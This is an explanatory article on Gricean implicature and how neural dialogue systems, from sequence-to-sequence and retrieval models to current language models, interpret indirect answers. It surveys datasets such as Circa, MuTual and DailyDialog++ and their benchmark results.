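# How neural dialogue systems interpret and produce implicatures

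## What an implicature is and what a dialogue system has to do with one

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. For example, if one person asks, "Want to get some dinner together?" and another replies, "I'd rather just go to bed," the first person easily understands that the answer is no. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term in lectures at Harvard in 1967. His theory, set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), is still the usual starting point in pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning.

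A neural dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation using a neural network trained on large amounts of text, instead of following hand-written rules. In the 2010s, most such systems were either sequence-to-sequence models, which write a reply word by word, or retrieval-based systems, which pick the best reply from a ready-made set. Large language models have since replaced both. When a user responds to a suggestion with "I'd rather just go to bed", any of these systems has to infer that the user is declining.

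The dinner exchange comes from *I'd rather just go to bed* by Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), which introduced Circa, a large collection of indirect answers. An indirect answer is a reply that conveys the answer to a question without stating it. Louis and colleagues summarise several reasons that linguists have given for answering this way: to explain a refusal, to address a follow-up question in advance, to prevent a wrong impression that a bare yes or no might leave, or to be polite.

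### From the words to "no"

Grice held that a hearer must be able to reconstruct an implicature as an argument, even if in practice the hearer grasps it at once. The argument draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the setting, background knowledge and a presumption that the speaker is cooperating. It also relies on both people having all of this available and knowing that they do. For the dinner exchange it runs roughly like this:

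1. The words report a preference. The speaker would like going to bed better than something else, and the question supplies the something else.
2. At face value that does not settle the matter, since people do go out to dinner when they would rather be in bed.
3. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating, so the remark presumably bears on the invitation.
4. Going to bed now and going out to dinner exclude each other, and a person who is free to decline an invitation usually does what they prefer.
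5. The remark is therefore a sensible reply if the speaker is not coming and an odd one if the speaker is.
6. The speaker can see that the hearer is able to work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it. So the speaker means the hearer to conclude that the answer is no.

A literal reading stops at step 2 and misses the implicature. The inference depends most on step 4, which consists of facts about beds, evenings and invitations that are not in the sentence. How far people actually reason this way is debated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, competent speakers usually recognise what someone means automatically and without effort. Grice required only that the argument be available, and a dialogue system likewise need not work through it, as long as it reaches the interpretation a hearer would.

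### The cooperative principle and the four maxims

Step 3 presumes what Grice called the cooperative principle, that each contribution should be what the conversation's shared purpose requires at that point. He saw talk as one kind of sensible joint activity. For example, someone helping to mend a car who sees that the job needs four screws hands over four, not two or six. Grice sorted the more specific rules under this principle, called maxims, into four groups.

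Under **Quantity**, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and, though Grice had doubts about the second part, no more. Suppose a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, and must know the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

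The maxim of **Quality** forbids saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. A man whose close friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." Everyone present knows he cannot believe this, so they look for a related claim that he could believe, and the nearest is the opposite.

**Relation** is the single instruction to be relevant. A driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." This answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had no petrol, so it implies that the garage is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol. The dinner refusal relies on the same maxim.

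Under the maxim of **manner**, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly. If a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home", rather than that the singer "sang" it, the longer wording suggests that something was badly wrong with the singing.

The teacher, the betrayed friend and the reviewer all flout a maxim, which means they break it so openly that the hearer cannot suspect deceit and looks for a meaning that would make the remark cooperative. The passer-by breaks no maxim. Sometimes two maxims conflict. Suppose a traveller planning a trip to France asks a helper where a friend lives, and the helper answers "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer gives less information than the traveller needs because naming a town would mean guessing, and it implicates that the helper does not know the town. A speaker can also break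 a maxim quietly, and then the hearer may come away with a false belief.

### Cancellation and logical consequence

One statement is a logical consequence of another if it cannot be false while the other is true. "Tom is 65" guarantees that Tom is over 60. Implicatures usually lack this guarantee. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but it is still true if they all do. Grice's explanation was that an implicature is carried by the act of saying the words, not by their content. The difference also matters for honesty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers, "I have to work." If she does have to work but knows that she will go anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

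Because of this gap, a speaker can cancel an implicature, which means withdrawing or weakening it with a later remark while leaving the original statement standing. "I'd rather just go to bed, but I promised, so give me ten minutes" accepts the invitation without contradiction. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is also coherent. A logical consequence can't be cancelled, so "Tom is 65, but he is not over 60" is a contradiction. The setting can also prevent an implicature from arising, for instance when the hearer already knows that the speaker is understating.

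Cancellation is a good but imperfect test for implicature. If someone asks "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and hears "Tom is 65", the speaker has implied a yes that also follows logically, so they cannot coherently take it back. Dialogue systems are mainly concerned with the ordinary case, in which the speaker can cancel the implicature. A system's interpretation of a remark therefore has to stay provisional, since the next sentence may show that a remark it reasonably took as "no" didn't mean that.

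### Implicatures that travel with a word, and those that do not

Grice distinguished generalized implicatures, which a form of words normally carries, from particularized ones, which depend on the occasion. The standard example of a generalized implicature is the inference from "some" to "not all". The hearer compares "some" with its alternatives, the other things the speaker could have said. "All" would have been just as short and more informative, so the speaker presumably was not in a position to use it.

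The dinner refusal is particularized, since the same sentence, "I'd rather just go to bed", would mean yes as a reply to "Are you tired?" In an example from Louis and colleagues, "Dinner would be lovely" accepts an invitation to dinner but declines one to lunch. A system could learn a good deal about "some" from the word alone, but it can't tell whether "Dinner would be lovely" accepts or declines without knowing the invitation.

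Even "some" does not always implicate "not all". If the question is "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the answer "Some athletes smoke" suggests that the speaker does not know about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper problem. "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "Some athletes smoke", so the reasoning that yields "not all" should also yield "not several", but listeners do not infer that. Critics conclude that Grice's argument seems convincing only because people already know what conclusion it should reach.

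Implicature also does not depend on real cooperation. Suppose a man is on trial for robbing a bank, and the prosecutor asks if he went there on the date in question. He may answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day", hoping to fool the jury, and the answer still implicates that he did not go to the bank. A programmer therefore cannot just write down the maxims and run them. The remaining options are formal models, which calculate what a speaker probably meant from an explicit list of alternatives, and training on examples of how people talk.

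### Common ground

Grice's argument works only if both people have the relevant facts and know that they both have them. This is called common ground, meaning what the people in a conversation mutually take to be true at a given moment. Information that two people share is not always common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she had addressed one message to both of them, her visit would have been common ground.

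Utterances rely on common ground and also change it. One simple model treats common ground as the set of ways the world might be, given everything the participants have accepted so far. Each accepted statement removes the possibilities it rules out. In this model, "I'd rather just go to bed" removes the possibilities in which the two have dinner together that evening, although its literal content does not rule them out. Adding "but I promised, so give me ten minutes" restores them. If the speaker doesn't add this and the inviter replies "Tomorrow, then?", the question makes sense only because both of them treat the refusal as settled.

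Dialogue systems start with less common ground than people do. In *Common Ground* (2025), the psychologist Herbert Clark points out that chatbots have no childhood, home town or profession, and belong to no community except that of English speakers, which limits the common ground a person can build with them. This limit matters less within a single conversation, because the system works out its reply from text that includes the earlier turns.

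### How developers build current systems

Developers train today's language models in stages, and a base model has completed only the first, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

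Next, instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on example requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that people or automatic judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the preference comparisons. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

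Chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. The user or researcher asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. With an implicature, the model can first state what the speaker meant and then reply.

### Interpreting, replying and producing

A dialogue system may have to interpret an implicature, respond to it, or produce one. Interpreting one means working out, for example, that "I'd rather just go to bed" means no. A fitting response would then be "Sleep well, another time", not "Great, which restaurant?". Responding can include acting. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a person who hears "Could you close the door?" closes it and does not usually just say "Yes". To produce an implicature, the system chooses words from which a listener will draw a conclusion that the words do not state. For example, it might answer a request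 for a table tonight with "They're full until Friday".

In principle, a system could have one of these abilities without another. "Sleep well" is a fitting reply to almost any mention of bed, so a system could give it without recognizing a refusal. A system could also reproduce polite refusals that are common in its training text and still misread an unfamiliar one from a user. Producing an implicature also requires the speaker to predict what a listener will infer, which interpreting one does not.

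Researchers mainly test these abilities with multiple-choice questions, where the model picks the intended meaning, or free-response questions, where it writes a reply or explanation that people or another model then judge. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that tests with only "yes" and "no" as options may oversimplify the reasoning involved. They had models explain in their own words what a speaker meant and why the speaker chose that wording. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers that people had checked.

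How well a model seems to understand implicatures can depend on the test. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) gave five open models short stories that ended in an indirect request, an ironic remark, a metaphor or a flouted maxim. They then checked whether each model's reply was closer to a reply that fitted the speaker's intended meaning or to one that fitted the literal words. On average, the models' replies were closer to the intended meaning 50 to 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models did worse than chance with flouted maxims, although they found the intended meaning more easily in a multiple-choice test on the same kind of material.

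Yerukola and colleagues suspect that listed options help because they show the form of the answer in advance and let the model compare candidates. But misinterpretation was not the only problem, since the best model still replied unsuitably a quarter of the time when told what the speaker meant and which figure of speech was used. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between knowing the meaning and using it in a reply is still useful.

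*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* by Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) is the closest comparison for production. It tested 14 models on the same items twice, once as judges of someone else's wording and once as speakers. Many were more accurate as judges. On a German task that required choosing between phrases such as "the sun" and "a sun", Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge than as a speaker. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time as speakers but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges, respectively.

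Success on an item in one role also did not reliably predict success on it in the other. On questions that rested on a false political claim, the small model LLaMA-8B had rejected the claim in 26 percent of the cases it later misjudged and in only 9 percent of those it judged correctly. For GPT-4o, success in one role was linked to success in the other. None of the tasks involved implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß warn that the pattern may not extend to it. They also cite research on more than 100,000 children, who typically understood language before they could produce it and understood more than they could say.

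## How sequence-to-sequence and retrieval systems choose a reply

Early conversational programs ran on hand-written rules. ELIZA (1966) searched the user's message for a keyword and applied a rule that turned the message into a reply. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford thesis on dialogue systems, the number of rules needed rises sharply as such a program becomes more sophisticated. In the 2010s, researchers instead trained neural networks on large collections of conversation. These collections contained many implicatures but no labels showing what anyone had implied. A network could learn about implied meaning only as far as doing so helped it predict or recognise the next reply.

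### Writing a reply one word at a time

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) applied to conversation the sequence-to-sequence method they had helped develop for machine translation. Their network was recurrent, meaning it read one word at a time and updated an internal state, a long list of numbers, after each word. The state after the last word served as a summary of the conversation so far. The network then gave every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the first word of the reply, picked one, fed it back in as input and repeated the process until it picked a marker that ended the reply.

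Write S for the conversation so far and T for the reply, made up of the words t₁, t₂ and so on. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given everything before it:

p(T|S) = p(t₁|S) × p(t₂|S, t₁) × p(t₃|S, t₁, t₂) × …

Training adjusts the network to raise log p(T|S) for the replies that people gave. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and doesn't change which reply ranks highest.

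This objective partly rewards picking up on implicatures. After a dinner invitation and the answer "I'd rather just go to bed", people often say something like "Another time, then". A network that has detected the refusal can predict that line better than one that has detected only the word "bed". But training rewards the network for predicting the wording, whether or not it uses the implicature to do so. Vinyals and Le themselves called this the wrong objective, because people converse to exchange information, usually over more than one turn, and predicting the next step does not capture that.

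Vinyals and Le's results were still impressive for 2015. They trained one network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles and compared it with CleverBot, a popular rule-based program, on 200 questions. At least three of the four human judges preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60. Most of the sample questions in the paper did not appear in the training data, so the network was not simply looking up answers. Its answers were inconsistent, though. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?"

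### Why "I don't know" wins

Sequence-to-sequence systems often gave dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. For "what is your name?", it gave "I don't know." an average log-probability of −0.91 and "My name is Robert." −1.55, where values closer to zero are more probable. For "How old are you?", "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. In their tests on film dialogue, four stock phrases, such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of the system's replies.

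These systems favor evasive replies because sensible replies are more varied. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 answers to "What is your name?". Twenty people say "I don't know" and the other 980 give their names, but no single name occurs more than ten times. A system that looks for the most probable reply will choose "I don't know", even though only 2 percent of people said it.

In Grice's terms, a reply like "I don't know" gives less information than the question calls for, and Li and colleagues warned that a program that always answers this way may seem uncooperative. The reply also doesn't show whether the system has understood anything, because it fits about as well after an acceptance as after a refusal.

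### Penalising replies that would fit anything

Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed how the system chose among possible replies. They used mutual information, which measures how much more often a message and a reply occur together than they would by chance:

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

A system can choose the reply T with the highest value of log p(T|S) − λ log p(T), where S is the preceding message. The probability of the reply without any message before it, p(T), is high for stock phrases, and the weight λ controls how strongly the rule penalizes them.

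Suppose a user turns down dinner by saying "I'd rather just go to bed". The probabilities in this table are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | p(T\|S) | p(T) | log p(T\|S) | log p(T\|S) − 0.5 log p(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.010 | 0.005 | −4.61 | −1.96 |
| "Sleep well, another time." | 0.002 | 0.00002 | −6.21 | −0.80 |
| "Great, which restaurant?" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −1.15 |

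Without the penalty, the system picks "I don't know". With the penalty, it picks "Sleep well, another time". But "Great, which restaurant?", which misses the refusal, also scores higher than "I don't know", because it is rare in general and fairly likely in a conversation about dinner. If the network had given this reply the same 0.002 as "Sleep well", it would have come first with a score of −0.46. The penalty favours replies that are specific to the message, which can include replies that misread it.

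Subtracting log p(T) penalises ordinary fluent English along with stock phrases, so the rule sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. They also used Bayes' theorem to rewrite the rule as (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T), where p(S|T) is the probability of the message given the reply. To apply this version, they had the original network generate a long list of candidates, which a second network, trained to predict messages from replies, helped to re-rank. This works only if the list contains something better than variations on "I don't know". *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes several later methods that therefore focused on making the list more varied.

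On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Crowd workers who compared replies to 1,000 messages preferred the re-ranked ones by a modest margin. They were told to favour specific replies, which re-ranking is meant to produce, so their preference partly reflects the instructions.

Randomly chosen replies from the film-dialogue system show that the penalty had mixed results. Given "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary system wrote "I don't know." and the penalised one wrote "Not long enough. Sorry, sir.", which implies that the speaker can't stay. But given "I did not get the report from an mi-6 agent", the penalised system wrote "You did the right thing, did you?". Neither objective requires the system to work out what a listener would infer.

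### Scoring ready-made replies

A retrieval-based system avoids ungrammatical output because it copies existing replies. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that developers can steer such a system fairly directly by adjusting how it ranks candidates, but that it handles conversational structure poorly and misses subtle differences between contexts.

The dual encoder in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, by Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), was an influential design. Lowe and colleagues collected almost a million two-person conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. One recurrent network turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, c, and an identical network turns a candidate reply into another list, r. The score of the candidate is

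σ(cᵀMr + b)

The learned matrix M converts r into a guess at the conversation that the reply would belong to. Multiplying that guess by cᵀ gives a score for how closely it matches the real conversation. Adding the learned number b shifts this score up or down, and σ turns it into a probability that the reply is the true one.

Training requires wrong replies as well as right ones, so Lowe and colleagues paired each true reply with one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data and trained the system to tell them apart. In one example, from a conversation about moving disk drives, the true reply suggests copying files over USB, while the random one gives commands for stopping a running program.

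They then tested whether the system could pick the true reply from ten candidates. The best version used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that copes better with long text, and succeeded 60.4 percent of the time. A simpler recurrent network succeeded 40.3 percent of the time. TF-IDF, a word-matching formula that gives rare words more weight, succeeded 41.0 percent of the time without a neural network, about four times the 10 percent expected from guessing.

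### What a random wrong reply teaches

After "Want to get some dinner together?" and "I'd rather just go to bed", a system trained to prefer the real reply to randomly drawn ones has to choose "Sleep well, another time" over something like "Which version of the driver are you running?". It can do this without recognising the refusal, because only the first reply is related to going to bed. It would need to recognise the refusal to reject "Great, which restaurant?", but a random draw from a million conversations will almost never produce that reply here, so training does very little to teach the system to recognise refusals.

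Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) point out in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that some replies chosen at random as "wrong" examples are actually suitable, and training then teaches the system to reject them. Indirect answers seem especially prone to this. "I have to work" declines almost any invitation, so it may well be chosen as a "wrong" reply to one.

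Lowe and colleagues saw part of the problem in 2015 and proposed choosing wrong replies that resemble the true one. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) had people write such replies. Their data set, DailyDialog++, has 11,429 conversations, each with five suitable replies and five unsuitable ones that deliberately reuse or echo words from the conversation. In one, a man boasts that he can do 30 push-ups a minute and his friend calls it impossible. One suitable reply, "Start your timer, here we go", implies that he is about to prove it. One unsuitable reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

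Sai and colleagues built a reply scorer by further training BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on general text, on 727 million Reddit conversations. The scorer separated suitable replies from random ones with 88.27 percent accuracy. Even with the extra training, its accuracy fell substantially when people had written the unsuitable replies.

Gupta and colleagues measured a similar drop. Their BERT model, trained on random wrong replies, was right 89.3 percent of the time when the wrong replies in the test were also random and 77.8 percent when people had written them. The poly-encoder, a retrieval model that scores candidates quickly in much the same way as a dual encoder, chose the right reply out of six 84.9 percent of the time against random alternatives and 68.4 percent against human-written ones. Training BERT on human-written wrong replies raised its accuracy on the human-written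 test to 91.2 percent, and training it on wrong replies they generated automatically raised it to about 87 percent.

The baseline models still tended to give low scores to suitable replies that addressed the conversation only indirectly, as implicatures do. For example, they scored "It is supposed to rain this week" as a poor reply to "Will you join us for the concert?" Gupta and colleagues attributed this to a lack of social and common-sense knowledge and left it for future work. Harder wrong replies may encourage the mistake, since many of them are wrong because they do not answer what was asked. One of their unsuitable replies to a waiter asking about the main course, for instance, is a remark about knowing how to make noodles. To accept the reply about rain and reject the one about noodles, a system has to know that rain is a reason to skip a concert.

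Researchers still use this kind of test. *DRE* (2025), a method for scoring dialogue with small and large language models together, used DailyDialog++ and had GPT-4 write similar wrong replies for two other data sets.

### A line copied from the conversation

In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested four models, all based on BERT or a similar model called ELECTRA, on Ubuntu conversations with ten candidate replies each. The models chose the true reply 84.2 percent of the time on average. With a line copied from the conversation in place of one of the nine wrong replies, the average fell to 25.9 percent, and the basic BERT model fell from 82.0 to 19.9 percent. A model that scores replies by how closely they relate to the conversation will naturally rate a line from that conversation highly.

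Whang and colleagues then added three training exercises. The model had to put a missing line back in its place, spot a line from another conversation, and pick out from a shuffled set the line that came just before the last one. This raised the average on the harder test to 37.7 percent, still far below the 86.2 percent the same models reached on the original test. The harder test shows that high scores on the standard test could come largely from recognising related text. It does not measure how well a model understands implicatures, because repeating an earlier line is a cruder error than misreading a refusal.

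### When every candidate is on topic

The MuTual data set (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing implied meaning. Annotators wrote its 8,860 problems from the questions and answer options in English listening exams for Chinese high-school students. In each problem, a system must choose among four replies on the same topic, only one of which makes sense. In one conversation, a man returns a woman's forgotten phone and she praises the restaurant where she has just eaten with her family. The right reply thanks her for the compliment. The wrong ones include an apology for her bad evening and a line that only a member of her family would say.

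Cui and colleagues sorted a sample of MuTual problems by type and found that 31 percent involved predicting what a speaker would do and 13 percent involved a speaker's attitude. Some problems require inferring something that nobody states. In one, a singer says that her legs shook and she almost fell at her first concert, and the correct reply is about how nervous she must have been. But MuTual also includes arithmetic and problems that combine several stated facts, so a system's overall score does not measure implicature alone.

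On MuTual, people chose the right reply 93.8 percent of the time. The best model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more data, at 71.3 percent. The dual encoder scored 26.0 percent, and guessing would give 25. Cui and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by picking the reply that made the whole text most probable. That reply was right 33.2 percent of the time, or 39.2 percent after further training on MuTual.

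When Cui and colleagues removed the conversation and left only the four candidate replies, RoBERTa still chose correctly 43.7 percent of the time, and a version that compared all four candidates together reached 47.7 percent. Cui and colleagues rightly took the drop in accuracy as evidence that the conversation matters. But both figures are well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the candidates themselves contain clues to the answer. Models can apparently learn what correct replies tend to look like without using the conversation.

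A harder version of the data set, MuTual-plus, replaces one candidate in each problem with a safe reply such as "Could you repeat that?". When the safe reply replaces the right one, it becomes the correct choice because no other candidate fits. The version of RoBERTa that compared candidates scored 40.2 percent when trained only on the original problems and 64.3 percent when trained on the new ones. A system therefore has to judge whether any of the specific replies is suitable, rather than simply avoid safe ones.

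A fitting reply is weak evidence that a system represents what a speaker implied, because the system may have matched the topic, learned which replies are common, or recognised the style of a correct option. A stronger test would keep the words the same and change what they imply. A system that has grasped the implicature should reply differently to "I'd rather just go to bed" when it answers "Are you tired?" than when it answers a dinner invitation. Researchers have also asked models, including dialogue-trained ones such as Facebook's BlenderBot, directly what an indirect answer means.

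### What current models inherit

Developers no longer build general chatbots mainly from dual encoders, but they still use related models to embed text, which means turning passages into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar ones. These embedding models often fetch documents for a language model to use in its answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared leading embedding models with a simple method that only records which words occur. The embedding models were far better on standard tests of surface meaning but only slightly better on seven data sets about implied meaning, speakers' attitudes and social or political meaning. Sun and colleagues blame training data that reward paraphrase and topical relevance. Training dual encoders with random wrong replies had a similar effect. The study did not test dialogue systems, and only some of the data sets concern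 implicature.

Developers train language models with the same objective as sequence-to-sequence systems. For a base model, they apply it to text of every kind. In instruction tuning, they maximise log p(T|S) as Vinyals and Le did, but with carefully chosen responses instead of film subtitles. If few of those responses are evasive, "I don't know" is no longer the most probable reply to a simple question.

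Preference tuning changes the training objective. In RLHF, the scoring model resembles the dual encoder in that it takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score. Unlike the dual encoder, it learns from pairs of responses to the same request, so topic alone seldom determines which is better, and judges can prefer a response that addresses the user's point over one that misses it. How much a model learns about implicature this way depends on how often such pairs occur and whether the judges notice the mistake.

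*The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much later training adds by having GPT-4 rate the conversational abilities of Pythia, a family of open language models, before and after further training. On one set of prompts, the rating for recognising the user's intent rose from 1.83 to 7.69 for the largest model listed (6.9 billion parameters) and from 1.00 to 1.45 for the smallest (160 million). The ratings do not measure implicature separately. Before further training, the largest model also scored only 1.68 for taking turns, so its low rating for intent may mean that it could not hold a conversation at all, even if it could infer what the user meant.

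## Interpreting indirect answers to yes-or-no questions

Asking a system what an indirect answer to a yes-or-no question means tests its understanding more directly than asking it to choose a reply. Such answers are common. Louis and colleagues found 6,327 yes-or-no questions in a collection of film dialogue, and only 53 percent of the replies contained "yes", "no", "maybe" or a similar word. Older studies they cite found that 13 percent of answers were indirect in face-to-face and telephone conversation, and 27 percent when one person was guiding another around a map.

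Researchers first trained classifiers to interpret indirect answers using thousands of labelled examples. Since about 2022, they have mostly given the task to language models with no special training for it.

### How Circa was made and what classifiers learned from it

Louis and colleagues built Circa, a collection of 34,268 pairs of yes-or-no questions and indirect answers. They wrote ten everyday situations, such as two colleagues leaving work on a Friday or a friend planning to buy a flat in New York. For each situation, 100 crowd workers wrote five questions each. Asking for five made the questions more varied, because people began with obvious ones (25 of the 100 asked "Do you like spicy food?") and then became more inventive. A different group answered up to 350 questions per situation, with ten people answering each question. They could not use "yes", "no" or similar words, but nobody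 told them which meaning to convey, so their answers include hesitations and conditions. Finally, five more workers judged how the person asking would interpret each answer.

Five workers labeled each question-answer pair, choosing from eight options. Louis and colleagues accepted a label if at least three of the five chose it, then trained classifiers on two versions of the labels. The six strict labels are yes, probably or sometimes yes, yes under some conditions, no, probably no, and in the middle. The relaxed version merges the "probably" labels into plain yes and no, leaving four. When someone asks "Are you interested in fishing this weekend?" and hears "It's supposed to rain", the strict label is "probably no" and the relaxed label is "no". All five workers agreed on 49 percent of pairs under the strict scheme and 71 percent under the relaxed one, so people often agree on whether an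 answer leans toward yes or no, but not on how strongly.

The classifiers were versions of BERT. Louis and colleagues also tried starting from a BERT model trained on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They turned the question "Do you like Italian food?" into the statement "I like Italian food". The answer "I love Tuscan food" supports the statement, so it means yes. "I prefer Mexican cuisine" counts as contradicting it, so it means no, although a person can prefer Mexican food and still like Italian food. That "no" is an implicature, which may help explain why the entailment model did badly before it was trained on Circa.

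| What the system used | Accuracy, four labels (%) | Accuracy, six labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| Entailment model, no training on Circa | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| BERT trained on Circa, question only | 56.0 | 52.8 |
| BERT trained on Circa, answer only | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| BERT trained on Circa, question and answer | 87.8 | 84.0 |
| The same, with entailment training first | 88.2 | 84.8 |
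| The same, average on a situation left out of training | 87.1 | 82.8 |
| The same, worst situation left out of training | 81.9 | 74.4 |

Entailment training added less than one point once the model also had Circa's labels, and on four labels the gain was not statistically significant.

The scores for partial input show that part of the task needs no reasoning about the exchange. The question alone helps because some questions nearly always get the same answer. All ten replies to "Ready for the weekend?" meant yes, and all ten replies to "Are you offering the asking price?" meant no. The answer alone is enough for about 82 percent of pairs, because people often give replies whose meaning is clear without the question, like "I would love to" or "I wish!".

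The model given both the question and the answer scores about six points higher than the model given only the answer, and the gain comes from the cases that most resemble particularized implicatures. "I really dislike bananas" sounds like a no, but it means yes when the question is whether there is anything the speaker absolutely won't eat. "I have plenty of energy" sounds like a yes, but it means no after "Do you need a nap?". Only the model that was also given the questions interpreted these two answers correctly.

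The classifiers were worst at telling qualified answers from definite ones. The best one labelled 69 percent of the "probably no" answers as plain "no". For example, it labelled "I prefer to read horror books" as "no" in reply to "Have you ever bought a romance novel?". The workers chose "probably no", since a horror reader may still have bought a romance once. A dialogue system that makes this error will treat an implicature as certain when the speaker could still cancel it.

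### Scripted and spontaneous conversation

Circa's writers were paid to answer isolated questions. In *I'll be there for you*, Damgaard, Toborek and colleagues (2021) instead took 5,930 question-answer pairs from the scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, and three of them labelled each pair with Circa's relaxed scheme. Some of the answers were direct in the original scripts. For example, Chandler answered a question about quitting with "No, I almost did", and the researchers deleted the "No".

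Damgaard and colleagues' most accurate classifier, a neural network using BERT word representations, scored 61.3 percent on the test pairs, against 49.1 percent for always answering yes. Adding Circa's training data lowered the score to 58.5 percent. The drop from Circa's 88 percent may partly reflect the different kind of network and a training set only about a quarter as large. But the scripted material is also clearly harder. Characters are sarcastic, and some change their minds from one sentence to the next. About 21 percent of the answers meant neither yes nor no, compared with 3 percent in Circa.

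The annotators disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, and the classifier made more mistakes on those. Damgaard and colleagues then added a layer that learned each annotator's habits. This hardly changed accuracy, but it raised F1 on the rare label "yes, subject to some conditions" from 14 to 39 out of 100 on the development data. F1 accounts for both the cases of a label that a model misses and the cases it wrongly gives that label.

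Wang, Rashid and Blanco (2024), in *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains*, tested how well training on the Circa dataset carries over to other conversations. They labelled 300 indirect answers from each of film scripts, tennis player interviews and role-played airline bookings as yes, no or in the middle. A classifier trained on Circa had an F1 of 0.93 on Circa itself, 0.40 on the interviews and 0.34 on the film scripts. Always choosing the most common label scored 0.34 on the interviews and 0.36 on the scripts, so training on Circa gave no benefit on the scripts.

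A major reason is that speakers outside the Circa dataset often avoid answering. In the film scripts, 55 percent of the indirect answers meant neither yes nor no, compared with 35 percent in the tennis interviews. For example, a film character who is asked whether a case involves the fire department replies that they can't give out any information. The classifier's most common mistakes included treating unresponsive answers, or replies that were themselves questions, as a yes or a no. A system interpreting an indirect answer must therefore first work out whether the speaker has answered at all.

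Wang and colleagues improved the scores with extra training data that they labelled automatically. They searched the same kinds of dialogue for questions that had received a plain "yes" or "no", and gradually replaced the older training data with these. Together with a set of real telephone conversations, this raised F1 to 0.59 on the interviews and 0.49 on the films. On the airline bookings, F1 reached 0.86, barely above the 0.84 from always answering yes. GPT-3.5, given four solved examples, scored 0.50, 0.31 and 0.59 on the three sets.

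*IndirectQA* (2024) extended this work to French and Spanish and found that conversational systems still had trouble with replies such as "Islands are generally by the sea" to the question "An island? By the sea?".

### Questions that begin with "why", "when" or "how"

An indirect answer to a question that is not yes-or-no can stand for any of a huge number of direct answers. Yusupujiang and Ginzburg (2023), in *Unravelling Indirect Answers to Wh-Questions*, collected what they believe is the first set of such answers. They define an indirect answer as one that does not answer the question directly but entails a direct answer when combined with a fact from the speakers' shared knowledge. For example, if someone asks when a line was last inspected and hears "It's inspected daily", it follows from what both people know about the day so far that the last inspection was today or yesterday.

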